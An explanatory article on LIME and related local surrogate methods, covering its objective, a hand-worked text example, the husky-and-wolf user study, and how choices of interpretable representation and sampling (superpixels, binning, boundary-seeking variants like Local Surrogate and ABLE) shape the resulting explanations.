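# LIME and local surrogate explanations of black-box predictions

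## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output of a machine-learning model. It alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented it as working on any classifier. It became one of the standard tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing the 2016 paper by January 2025.

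A black box is a model that a person can query for outputs without using any knowledge of its inner workings. Those workings may be secret, or they may be open to inspection but too large to follow, as in a neural network with millions of weights. Here f is the black box and x is the instance, the single input whose prediction needs explaining. When f is a classifier, f(x) is the probability the model assigns to one class, such as "positive review". With several classes, LIME explains the probability of each one separately.

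People who must act on a prediction often have knowledge they could use to check it if they knew the reasons behind it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. Given only the prediction, the doctor can either accept it or ignore it. If a short explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, the doctor can compare those reasons with medical knowledge.

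Developers also have reason to want explanations, because a high score on held-out test data can mislead. A blog post by the paper's lead author, *LIME* (April 2016), describes a random forest of 500 decision trees that sorted newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity" with 92.4% test accuracy. For one correctly classified message, the explanation consisted mostly of words from the e-mail header, such as "Host" and "NNTP". Another header word, "Posting", appeared in more than a fifth of the training messages but only twice among those on Christianity. The test set had the same pattern, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

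Twenty years before LIME appeared in 2016, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried neural networks as black boxes and grew decision trees to imitate them. On four datasets the trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. Such a tree is a global surrogate, meaning that it has to approximate the network on all inputs. This gets harder as the model grows more complicated and the reader still wants a small tree. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained single predictions instead. They used the gradient of the class probability at x, a list of numbers showing how a slight increase in each feature would change the prediction. However, the gradient is close to zero wherever the probability is flat, which Ribeiro and colleagues point out is common for confident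 predictions. It also refers to the model's own features, which may mean nothing to a person. LIME queries the model as Craven and Shavlik did, but it explains single predictions, and the explanation can use different inputs from those of the model.

### The objective

In LIME the explanation of x is itself a small model, the surrogate g. The 2016 paper defines the best surrogate as the one that minimises a sum of two terms:

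ξ(x) = arg min over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation and G is the family of candidate models. Ribeiro and colleagues mention decision trees and rule lists as possible families, but the version they built and tested uses linear models.

The surrogate does not take the raw input. It takes an interpretable representation, a list of d human-readable parts such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels). A vector z of ones and zeros describes each perturbed sample, with a one for every part kept and a zero for every part removed or changed. The instance itself corresponds to a vector of ones. Writing h(z) for the altered text or image that z describes, a linear surrogate has the form

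g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

and the misfit is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed samples:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · [ f(h(z)) − g(z) ]²

The function π makes the surrogate local by giving each sample a weight that shrinks with its distance from the instance x, at a rate set by the kernel width. An error on a sample that keeps most of x's words therefore adds more to the loss than the same error on a sample missing most of them.

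The last term, Ω(g), measures complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. In the paper's text experiments it works as a hard limit, because it is zero for up to K words and infinite beyond that. Without such a limit, a linear explanation of a long document would list hundreds of small weights, which few readers could use.

LIME fits the surrogate to the black box's outputs, including its mistakes, and never uses the correct label of x. A perfect surrogate for a bad model therefore reproduces the bad model. This is intentional, because the explanation is meant to describe the model's behaviour. A person has to judge whether that behaviour makes sense.

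### From the instance to the explanation

The algorithm has six steps. It first describes the instance as a list of parts. For the review "not bad film", the parts are the three words, regardless of how the classifier encodes them numerically.

LIME then creates perturbed samples, which are copies of the instance with parts switched off at random. "Not film" and "bad" are two perturbed samples of the review, with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). By default, the paper's software package creates 5,000 samples for a text and 1,000 for an image.

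In the third step, the program passes every altered copy to the black box and stores the output. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) observe in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that LIME requires only the ability to query the black box many times, which helps explain the method's popularity. These queries also take up most of the running time. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one image prediction from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. The size of the training set does not affect the running time.

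The program then gives each sample its weight π(z) and fits the surrogate to the weighted samples. The paper and the package differ at this step. Finding the best set of K words directly is intractable, so the paper uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and a strong penalty sets most of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso relaxes the penalty until K parts have entered the model, keeps those parts, and recomputes their coefficients by weighted least squares with no penalty.

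By default, the package fits a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients. Ridge shrinks coefficients towards zero but does not normally remove any, so the package has to choose which parts to show in a separate step. According to LIME's package documentation, the default method depends on how many parts the user wants. For six or fewer, the package adds parts one at a time (forward selection). For more than six, it fits a model with all of them and keeps those with the largest weights. Lasso is still available as an option.

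The two fits usually produce only slightly different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau note that the ridge penalty has a constant of 1, which hardly matters against a sum over 5,000 samples when the text has a few dozen distinct words. The penalty has more influence if the user sharply reduces the number of samples.

Finally, the program displays the result. For a text, it highlights words and draws a bar for each coefficient, using one colour for words that raise the probability of the class and another for words that lower it. For an image, the paper's figures show only the superpixels with positive coefficients and grey out the rest. In one example, Inception's top prediction for a photograph showing an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. The superpixels LIME selected for that prediction included the fretboard, which both instruments have.

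The display can be hard to interpret without an introduction. Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, showed LIME's output for a rain forecast to six people who had never encountered explainable AI, three of whom knew some machine learning. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their ability to interpret it at 3.66 on average, and at 7.66 after an introduction. One source of confusion was that the numbers did not seem to add up. In one display, afternoon humidity had a score of 0.31 in favour of rain, although the model's predicted probability of rain was 0.21. A score can exceed the predicted probability without any error, because coefficients can be negative as well as positive. All the coefficients plus the intercept w₀, which the chart leaves out, add up to the surrogate's output, which may differ from the black box's output.

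### A worked example

A small example worked by hand shows where such a gap comes from. Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "not bad film" a 0.8 probability of being positive. It outputs 0.8 whenever "not" and "bad" are both present, 0.1 when "bad" appears without "not", and 0.4 otherwise, so the word "film" has no effect.

Three words allow eight subsets, including the empty text. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the perturbed samples be these eight, each once and all with equal weight, and fit the surrogate by ordinary least squares. Because every combination occurs equally often, the coefficient of a word is just the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

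- "not": (0.8 + 0.4)/2 − (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35
- "bad": (0.8 + 0.1)/2 − (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05
- "film": 0

The eight outputs average 0.425, so the intercept is 0.225 and the surrogate is g(z) = 0.225 + 0.35 · not + 0.05 · bad. Each row below covers two subsets, one with "film" and one without.

| Words kept | Black box | Surrogate | Black box minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
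| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.625 | +0.175 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.575 | −0.175 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| neither | 0.4 | 0.225 | +0.175 |

The surrogate gives 0.625 for the review itself, while the model gives 0.8. A reader who sees a coefficient of +0.05 for "bad" would conclude that the word barely matters, but deleting it from the review lowers the model's output from 0.8 to 0.4. Adding "bad" lowers the output by 0.3 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is present. The coefficient is the average of these two effects, so it describes neither case. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient per word, so it cannot represent how the effect of one word depends on another.

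The same reading works well when words act more or less independently. In the newsgroup example, the forest gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57, and the coefficients of "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12. Subtracting both predicts 0.31 for the message without those words, and the blog post reports that the forest's actual output was close to that. By contrast, subtracting the coefficient of "bad" in the review example predicts 0.75, far from the true 0.4.

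A user can get some warning of this from R², the coefficient of determination, which the package returns with every explanation. R² compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of the crudest possible surrogate, one that outputs the average for every sample:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) · [ f(h(z)) − g(z) ]² / Σ π(z) · [ f(h(z)) − f̄ ]²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than the average. In the example the surrogate's squared errors sum to 8 × 0.175² = 0.245, and the squared distances from 0.425 sum to 0.495. R² is 1 − 0.245/0.495, or about 0.5, so the linear surrogate accounts for roughly half of the variation in the model's outputs.

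R² summarizes the fit over all the perturbed samples, and the instance is only one of them, so R² can be high even when the surrogate's prediction for the instance is far from f(x). The package also returns that prediction, which is worth checking for this reason. R² also ignores scale. If every output in the example lay ten times closer to the average, the errors would be ten times smaller and R² would still be about 0.5. Readers do notice R² once they know what it means. Four of Dieber and Kirrane's six interviewees remarked on the low values in the displays they saw and doubted the prediction as a result.

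This regression can also use other weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, the best-known relative of LIME, which solves almost the same least-squares problem but has no complexity term and uses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory and credit each part with its average contribution over all orders in which the parts could be added. The weights are infinite for the intact instance and the fully emptied one, which forces the surrogate to match the black box at both. For "not bad film", the coefficients happen to stay at +0.35 and +0.05, but the intercept rises to 0.4 and the total comes to exactly 0.8.

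### The husky and wolf study

Calculation cannot show whether explanations of this kind help anyone. The 2016 paper reports simulations, two experiments with crowd workers, and a small study of whether people can spot a faulty model. The small study has become the standard illustration of what LIME is for.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

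The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct; the two mistakes were a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

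| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is more impressive because it records what the students understood as well as how they felt. But the design has several limitations. No group looked at the ten images a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look, or from students taking the repeated question as a hint. Nobody saw explanations from a competing method, so the result cannot be attributed to LIME in particular. The study also did not include a sound classifier. Trust would have fallen in the same way if seeing an explanation made students suspicious of any model, whereas a useful method should also preserve trust in a good one. The authors call the sample small.

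A control group matters in user experiments because a poor explanation can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants who received uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than participants who received none.

The fault was also easy to find, because snow is visible and fills whole superpixels, and 12 of the students had thought of it unaided. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test. They asked 200 participants to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment, with a control condition that showed only the predictions. One of two groups knew in advance which misleading signals the model might have picked up. The explanations were heat maps based on gradients, scores for named concepts, and lists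 of influential training images. None of these helped the uninformed group detect that a model relied on such a signal. Among the informed, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible signals. The user study did not include LIME, so it did not test whether LIME's superpixels would have done better with participants who had no idea what to look for.

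## Describing the input as words, image regions or value ranges

The students in the wolf study could find the snow because it filled whole superpixels, and LIME assigns each superpixel a coefficient. A surrogate can only assign importance to the parts it is given, so the choice of parts limits what an explanation can contain even before the first query to the black box. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the interpretable representation also defines the question the explanation answers. They complain that many explanation tools just use defaults. LIME's defaults are as follows.

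| Data | One part | Meaning of a one | Meaning of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A distinct word | The word stays | All its occurrences disappear |
| Image | A superpixel | The original pixels stay | One flat colour covers the patch |
| Table | A column | Same value range or category as the instance | Any other range or category |

### Words

By default, LIME represents a text with one part per distinct word. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that if "good" appears ten times in a review, setting its part to zero deletes all ten. In "the food was good but the service was not good", the two uses of "good" express opposite opinions but share one coefficient. The LIME package has a setting that makes each occurrence a separate part. DIANNA, a toolkit that includes a version of LIME, turns this setting on by default. ferret, another explanation toolkit, applies the setting to the model's own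 tokens, which are often fragments of words.

LIME deletes words but never reorders them. A model may respond differently to "man bites dog" and "dog bites man", but every perturbed sample of the first sentence keeps the remaining words in their original order, so no coefficient can show the difference. Random deletion also produces ungrammatical fragments that few people would write, and the black box's training data may have contained nothing like them.

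Deleting a word can also change the values of the words that remain. Many older text classifiers use TF-IDF, an encoding that gives high values to words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere, and rescales the values so that their squares sum to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau note that this rescaling makes the effect of a deletion hard to follow. If a text consists of two equally important words, each has a value of about 0.71, and deleting one raises the other to 1.

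Some versions leave a placeholder where the word was, as in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which replaces each removed word with the token for unknown words. This preserves the text's length and the positions of the other words. SS-LIME, a variant in the 2025 survey by Knab and colleagues, substitutes words of similar meaning, so the samples read more naturally. But each coefficient then measures the effect of swapping a word for a near-synonym, which may be small even for a word the model depends on. Deletion is still the usual practice, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026).

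Sokol and Flach suggest grouping words that belong together. If the review "not bad film" is split into "not bad" and "film", the model outputs 0.8 when "not bad" is present and 0.4 when it is absent. A surrogate with an intercept of 0.4 and a coefficient of +0.4 for "not bad" reproduces every output exactly, whereas the surrogate with three separate words accounted for only half of the variation. However, no sample now contains "bad" without "not", so the explanation cannot show that "bad" alone lowers the output to 0.1.

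### Image regions and what replaces them

For images, LIME groups pixels into regions called superpixels, because there are too many single pixels and hiding one rarely changes a prediction. The default grouping algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour, and estimates how densely other points surround it. It then links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser spot and cuts the links that exceed a maximum length. Each group of pixels that remains linked is a superpixel. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports an average of about 60 superpixels per image in a test on photographs.

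A text classifier accepts a shorter text, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to put a reference value in the place of whatever it removes. For a pixel u in superpixel j, the altered image has the value

z_j · x_u + (1 − z_j) · r_u

where x_u is the original value and r_u the reference value. The 2016 paper greyed superpixels out. The package uses each superpixel's own mean colour unless the user picks a fixed one.

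A coefficient therefore measures the difference between the content of a region and its replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui work this out for the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each pixel by a weight λ_u and adds up the results. There the coefficient of superpixel j comes to

Σ λ_u · (x_u − r_u), summed over the pixels u in the superpixel.

In one experiment with a handwritten digit, the model's weights were largest in the lower right corner, but the superpixel there had a coefficient of zero because both it and the reference value were entirely black. Using the superpixel's mean colour as the reference can also produce a zero coefficient. If the model gives every pixel in the superpixel the same weight, the differences from the mean cancel, and the coefficient is exactly zero however strongly the model relies on the superpixel's brightness.

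The problem also occurs with real networks. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83% and covered all but one of its superpixels. The probability was still 77% when they filled each covered superpixel with its mean colour, but fell to 9% when they used black. A mean colour barely changes a superpixel that was already nearly uniform, and the edges between neighbouring superpixels remain visible, so the covered photograph was still similar enough to the original for the network to give it the same label. Smaller superpixels make this worse because they tend to be more uniform.

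A black or grey fill hides more, but it assumes that the classifier treats the colour as neutral. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) found evidence against this assumption in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They collected 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out samples from 200 images, and the classifier's top label for about 20.5% of them was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). In another case, greying out the surroundings of a freight car cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. A surrogate fitted to such outputs partly describes how the network reacts to grey patches.

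Agarwal and Nguyen's alternative, LIME-G, fills the removed regions with an inpainter, a neural network that generates plausible content for a gap in a picture. To check that inpainting removes an object, they first filled in the bird's outline in 1,000 photographs and used a classifier to identify the species. The classifier was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out and 8.9% after inpainting. Random noise reduced accuracy further, to 4.4%, but it looks nothing like a photograph.

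They then compared LIME-G with LIME on 2,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 2,000 pictures of scenes, and found modest gains. On ImageNet, the box around the highlighted area missed the labelled object in 26.55% of cases with LIME-G and 28.05% with LIME. A deletion test blanks out pixels in order of their supposed importance and averages the remaining probability of the class, so lower is better. LIME-G reduced that score from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on the scenes. The two methods were level on a measure of whether the most highlighted patch alone is enough for the classifier. LIME-G's explanations also varied less between random seeds, although LIME was steadier on most images of birds and medium-sized objects.

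The first two measures can't establish whether LIME-G is more faithful. An explanation can score well on the box test by highlighting the object even when the network relies on the background, and the deletion test blanks out pixels, which again produces unnatural images. The inpainter also makes mistakes, such as adding feathers and beaks to the scenery when given only a bird and asked to fill in the background. It is also slow. At 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, filling LIME's default 1,000 samples takes more than three minutes.

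### Where to draw the boundaries

Even with a perfect reference value, the coefficients depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that outputs 1 when it sees a complete shape and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it is spread over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), because hiding any one of them matters only when all the others are visible. Four superpixels therefore get about 1/8 each, which sums to only 1/2. The coefficients don't depend on how much of the shape each superpixel holds, so if a few pixels cross a boundary, the coefficient of the superpixel that holds the rest falls from 1 to about 1/2.

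Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested whether other segmentation algorithms do better than quickshift. They trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells (96.4% test accuracy) and took 85 infected cells that it had classified correctly, each with a single visible sign of infection. For each cell, they used the Jaccard coefficient (the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together) to compare LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as the sign.

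Quickshift with LIME's default settings scored 0.52 on average. Felzenszwalb's method, which merges neighbouring pixels while the differences within a region stay small, scored 0.86. SLIC, which clusters pixels around the points of a regular grid, scored 0.96, and compact watershed, which grows regions outwards from a set of starting points, scored 0.98. But Schallner and colleagues had tuned these three to maximise this score. Quickshift reached 0.89 when tuned the same way, so tuning alone closed about four fifths of the gap between the default and the best result. They also warn against generalising from small, compact parasites, because Felzenszwalb's uneven regions might suit large, irregular features better. A planned second test on tobacco plants yielded no results because the classifier was no better than chance.

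A person can also draw the regions. In *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), the user outlines an area by hand or uploads an outline, and the program divides the inside and the outside separately so that no superpixel crosses the line. For ten handwritten digits with added noise, explanations based on a hand-drawn outline changed less than LIME's when the noise was strong, and about as much when it was weak. Twenty people who tried both tools on photographs rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, most clearly for the boundaries and the control over the number of superpixels. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that users will not outline something they fail to notice or do not expect to matter, and this is a serious drawback in a tool for finding unexpected faults.

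DSEG-LIME, introduced in *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024), divides the image into regions using Segment Anything, a large neural network that outlines the objects in almost any picture. These outlines often overlap, as with a car and its door, so DSEG-LIME arranges them in a tree with the larger region on top. It discards regions of fewer than 500 pixels, adds leftover pixels to the nearest region, and runs LIME on the top level. If the car matters to the prediction, the user can request a second round that splits it into doors, windows and other parts.

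The evaluation used 100 ImageNet photographs and an image classifier called EfficientNetB4, with the other algorithms tuned to produce similar numbers of regions. The deletion check counts how often the prediction changed when the highlighted regions were removed, and the preservation check counts how often it stayed the same when only those regions remained. The evaluation also had 87 online participants rate explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5.

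| Segmentation | Deletion check (of 100) | Preservation check (of 100) | Size score (lower is smaller) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

The large lead on the deletion check fits the theory about split shapes, because removing a region that covers the whole object removes all of the evidence at once. Some of the lead may come from size, since DSEG's explanations were also the largest. DSEG was slightly behind watershed on preservation. The ratings show that people like explanations made of recognisable objects, but, as the paper notes, this does not mean the network uses the same objects. The paper also reports that DSEG can do worse than the older algorithms where finding meaningful regions takes specialist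 knowledge.

Hiding superpixels cannot reveal that a model depends on a property of the whole image, however the boundaries are drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding one superpixel leaves the rest sepia. If hidden superpixels are filled with their mean colour, the photograph keeps its tint even when all of them are hidden. Detecting such a dependence requires changing the property itself. LIMEcraft lets the user recolour, rotate, move or enlarge a region. When its developers recoloured a mole in a skin photograph, a classifier's prediction changed from melanocytic naevus, with a probability of 54.79%, to benign keratosis, with 99.80%. This revealed a dependence on colour that a map of important superpixels would not have shown.

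### Value ranges in tables

The columns of a table usually mean something to people already, but a vector of ones and zeros still needs a definition of "present". For a category such as "married", a one can mean "same category as the instance". The same rule fails for numbers. Sokol and Flach observe that if a product contains 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, then 0 grams and 100 grams would both count as "absent", while a person thinks in terms such as "high sugar content". LIME therefore divides each numeric column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. A one means that a sample's value falls into the same bin as the instance's.

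Binning hides any variation in the model's output within a bin, and it treats all the other bins as one group. Suppose a lending model depends only on age and gives a 0.9 probability of approval to anyone under 50 and 0.1 to everyone else. The quartiles are 30, 42 and 58, and the applicant is 45. The applicant's bin runs from 42 to 58, and if the sampled ages in it fall evenly on either side of 50, the average output there is 0.5. The two younger bins average 0.9 and the oldest averages 0.1, so the average across these three is about 0.63. With equally weighted samples, the coefficient is 0.5 − 0.63, or about −0.13. The chart would list "age between 42 and 58" as a reason against approval, although the model gives this applicant its highest possible output. Binning can also make some coefficients zero for certain numbers of bins.

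Binning also cannot be undone, because a bin does not determine a single number. For a text or an image, each vector z stands for exactly one altered input once the reference value is fixed. For a binned feature, LIME has to sample a value. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) explain in *bLIMEy* that LIME draws it from a normal distribution fitted to the training values in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. Two samples with the same vector can therefore have different values and get different outputs from the black box, but the surrogate gives both the same prediction. Even a sample with a one in every position may differ from the instance.

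Sokol and colleagues propose reversing the order by drawing complete rows of numbers first, querying the black box with them, and then converting them into ones and zeros. This keeps the original numbers, so none have to be invented. The samples must then come from close to the instance, since the bins no longer restrict them to that area. Sokol and Flach recommend placing the cuts where the black box's predictions change. In the lending example, a cut at 50 would put the applicant in a bin where every output is 0.9. They also criticise using one set of bins for every instance, comparing it to laying one photograph's superpixels over an unrelated photograph.

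The bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself") framework splits a local surrogate method into three modules that users can exchange: the interpretable representation, the sampling, and the model that produces the explanation. The modules still affect one another. One of the framework's examples is an earlier study that replaced LIME's sampling for tables with a more local method and reported an improvement, but also switched off the binning. Without bins, LIME draws its samples with a spread calculated from the whole dataset, so the study compared its method with a less local version of LIME than the one people normally use.

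Other researchers have adapted LIME to new kinds of data by changing the representation. According to the 2025 survey, audioLIME separates a recording into sources such as vocals, piano and drums and uses these as the parts, so that a listener can hear the explanation. Several methods for time series similarly split the data into meaningful segments. Combining such ideas is harder than the modular design suggests, because the survey found no public code for half of the LIME variants it covered.

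## Choosing which altered inputs to test

After LIME divides an instance into parts, it selects which parts to switch off in each perturbed sample. It fits the surrogate only to the black box's outputs on these samples, so a different selection can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. LIME has separate default samplers for text, images and tables.

### The default samplers

According to Mardaoui and Garreau, LIME alters a text with d distinct words by first picking at random how many of them to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely. It then picks which ones, with every set of that size equally likely. For an image, LIME keeps each superpixel independently with probability one half, according to Garreau and Mardaoui.

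The two rules produce very different samples. In a text with 60 distinct words, one sample in six loses ten words or fewer and so stays close to the original. In an image with 60 superpixels, about 99% of samples have between 20 and 40 of them hidden, and only about one in 12 million has ten or fewer hidden. LIME's default 1,000 image samples will therefore almost never include a lightly altered image.

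The sampler can change the coefficients even in a three-word text. The calculation for "not bad film" used each of the eight possible subsets once and gave +0.35 for "not", +0.05 for "bad" and 0 for "film". LIME's text sampler would produce the empty text a third of the time and each of the six partial texts a ninth of the time. It never produces the full text, but LIME adds that to the samples once. With equal weights, the coefficients become +0.23 for "not", −0.07 for "bad" and −0.12 for "film". The model ignores "film", but almost every sample that contains both "not" and "bad" lacks "film", so the highest output occurs mostly when "film" is missing. With LIME's default weights, the coefficient for "film" is still −0.12. This distortion is much smaller in a long text.

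For tabular data, LIME draws a value for each column separately. For a numeric column, it picks one of four bins at random, each with a probability of about one quarter, and then draws a value from the normal distribution it has fitted to that bin (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). For a categorical column, it draws each value with a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

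These draws don't depend on the instance. It only determines where the ones and zeros go and how much weight each sample gets. With ten numeric columns, the average sample shares two or three bins with the instance, and only about one sample in a million shares all ten. If the user turns binning off, LIME draws each number from a normal distribution centred on the column's mean. The package documentation lists an option to centre it on the instance instead, but this is off by default. *GLIME*, a later variant, draws samples near the instance rather than relying on weights alone to keep the explanation local.

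LIME also draws each column independently of the others. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two columns may therefore be highly correlated in the training data but independent in the samples. Suppose a table lists age and years of work experience, the youngest quarter of people are between 18 and 30, and the most experienced quarter have worked for 25 to 45 years. LIME combines these two bins in one sample out of sixteen, or about 310 of its default 5,000. These records, such as a 22-year-old with 35 years of experience, are all impossible. The black box still returns an output for each one, and LIME fits the surrogate to these outputs.

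### Sampling near the decision boundary

For a classifier, samples farther from the instance may be more useful than the closest ones. Suppose a model approves every loan applicant who earns more than 50,000, and the instance is an applicant who earns 80,000. If the samples range from 70,000 to 90,000, the model approves all of them, and a surrogate fitted to these decisions gives income a coefficient of zero. Samples from the whole dataset reach the boundary (the points where the decision changes), but in a complicated model they also reach many parts of it that have little to do with this applicant.

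Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed this on 1,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a random forest on the points and used LIME to explain its predictions at three different places. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one, but LIME's straight-line approximations all had similar slopes, close to the overall trend of the data. They concluded that features that influence predictions everywhere can hide features that matter only locally.

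Local Surrogate, an alternative to LIME, first finds the nearest decision boundary. It generates points in a ball around the instance and enlarges the ball until the black box assigns one of them a different class from the instance. It then draws samples uniformly from a second ball, centred on that point, and fits the surrogate to them. These samples come from both sides of the boundary, however far the instance is from it.

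To compare the methods, Laugel and colleagues drew new points from a small ball around each test instance and measured how well the surrogate separated the black box's two classes there. They used AUC, the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random point from one class than to a random point from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also included a version of LIME with a narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset.

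| Dataset | LIME, default kernel | LIME, narrowed kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the crescents, narrowing the kernel improved results almost as much as the new sampler did. On the four real datasets, narrowing helped little or not at all, and Local Surrogate scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher than the narrowed version. The comparison has two weaknesses. Laugel and colleagues describe LIME with binning off, which is not the default. AUC requires points from both classes, so it cannot assess an explanation in a region where the black box always gives the same answer.

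Moving the samples also changes what the coefficients mean. They now describe what separates the two classes at the nearest boundary, which may be some distance from the instance. This suits a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but it is less suited to explaining why the model gave one applicant a probability of 0.93 and another 0.88.

US-LIME stays closer to the original method. It generates many samples, then favours those whose predicted probabilities show that the black box is uncertain and filters out those too far from the instance. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, November 2025) looks for the boundary much more directly. It creates 150 neighbours by adding a little random noise to the instance. For each neighbour, it runs an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that makes the model switch class. A second attack starts from the result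 and switches the class back. The two end points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all 150 pairs.

Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, on six datasets and three types of neural network. They measured fidelity by R² and also checked whether slightly changing the instance altered the five most important features. To score the overlap between the top-five lists before and after the change, they divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The comparison included CALIME, a method based on causal relations.

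| Method | Mean R² | Mean overlap | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, repeated gradient steps | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE, adaptive gradient steps | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.4–1.4 |
| ABLE, single gradient step | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1–0.5 |
| ABLE, queries only | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1–4.1 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52–65 |
| US-LIME | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.1–0.4 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1–0.2 |

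A version of ABLE had the highest R² in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network, but Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE had to match the network only within a small ball around the instance, while LIME had to match it on samples from across the data, which is harder for any linear model. Enlarging ABLE's ball to five times its radius lowered its average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, so neighbourhood size may not explain the whole gap, but even the larger ball is small compared with LIME's neighbourhood. A fair test would score all the surrogates on the same points, as Laugel and colleagues did.

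Three of the four versions also use the network's gradients, so they do not treat it as a black box. The version that only needs queries has the lowest R² of the four and takes about twenty times as long as LIME.

### Learning from the data where to sample

Other methods use the training data to avoid impossible records or reduce their influence. The simplest option is to use real rows instead of artificial samples, as DLIME does with the rows in the cluster nearest the instance. Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) object in *ALIME* that a black box may have memorised its training rows, in which case its outputs on them reveal little about how it treats new cases.

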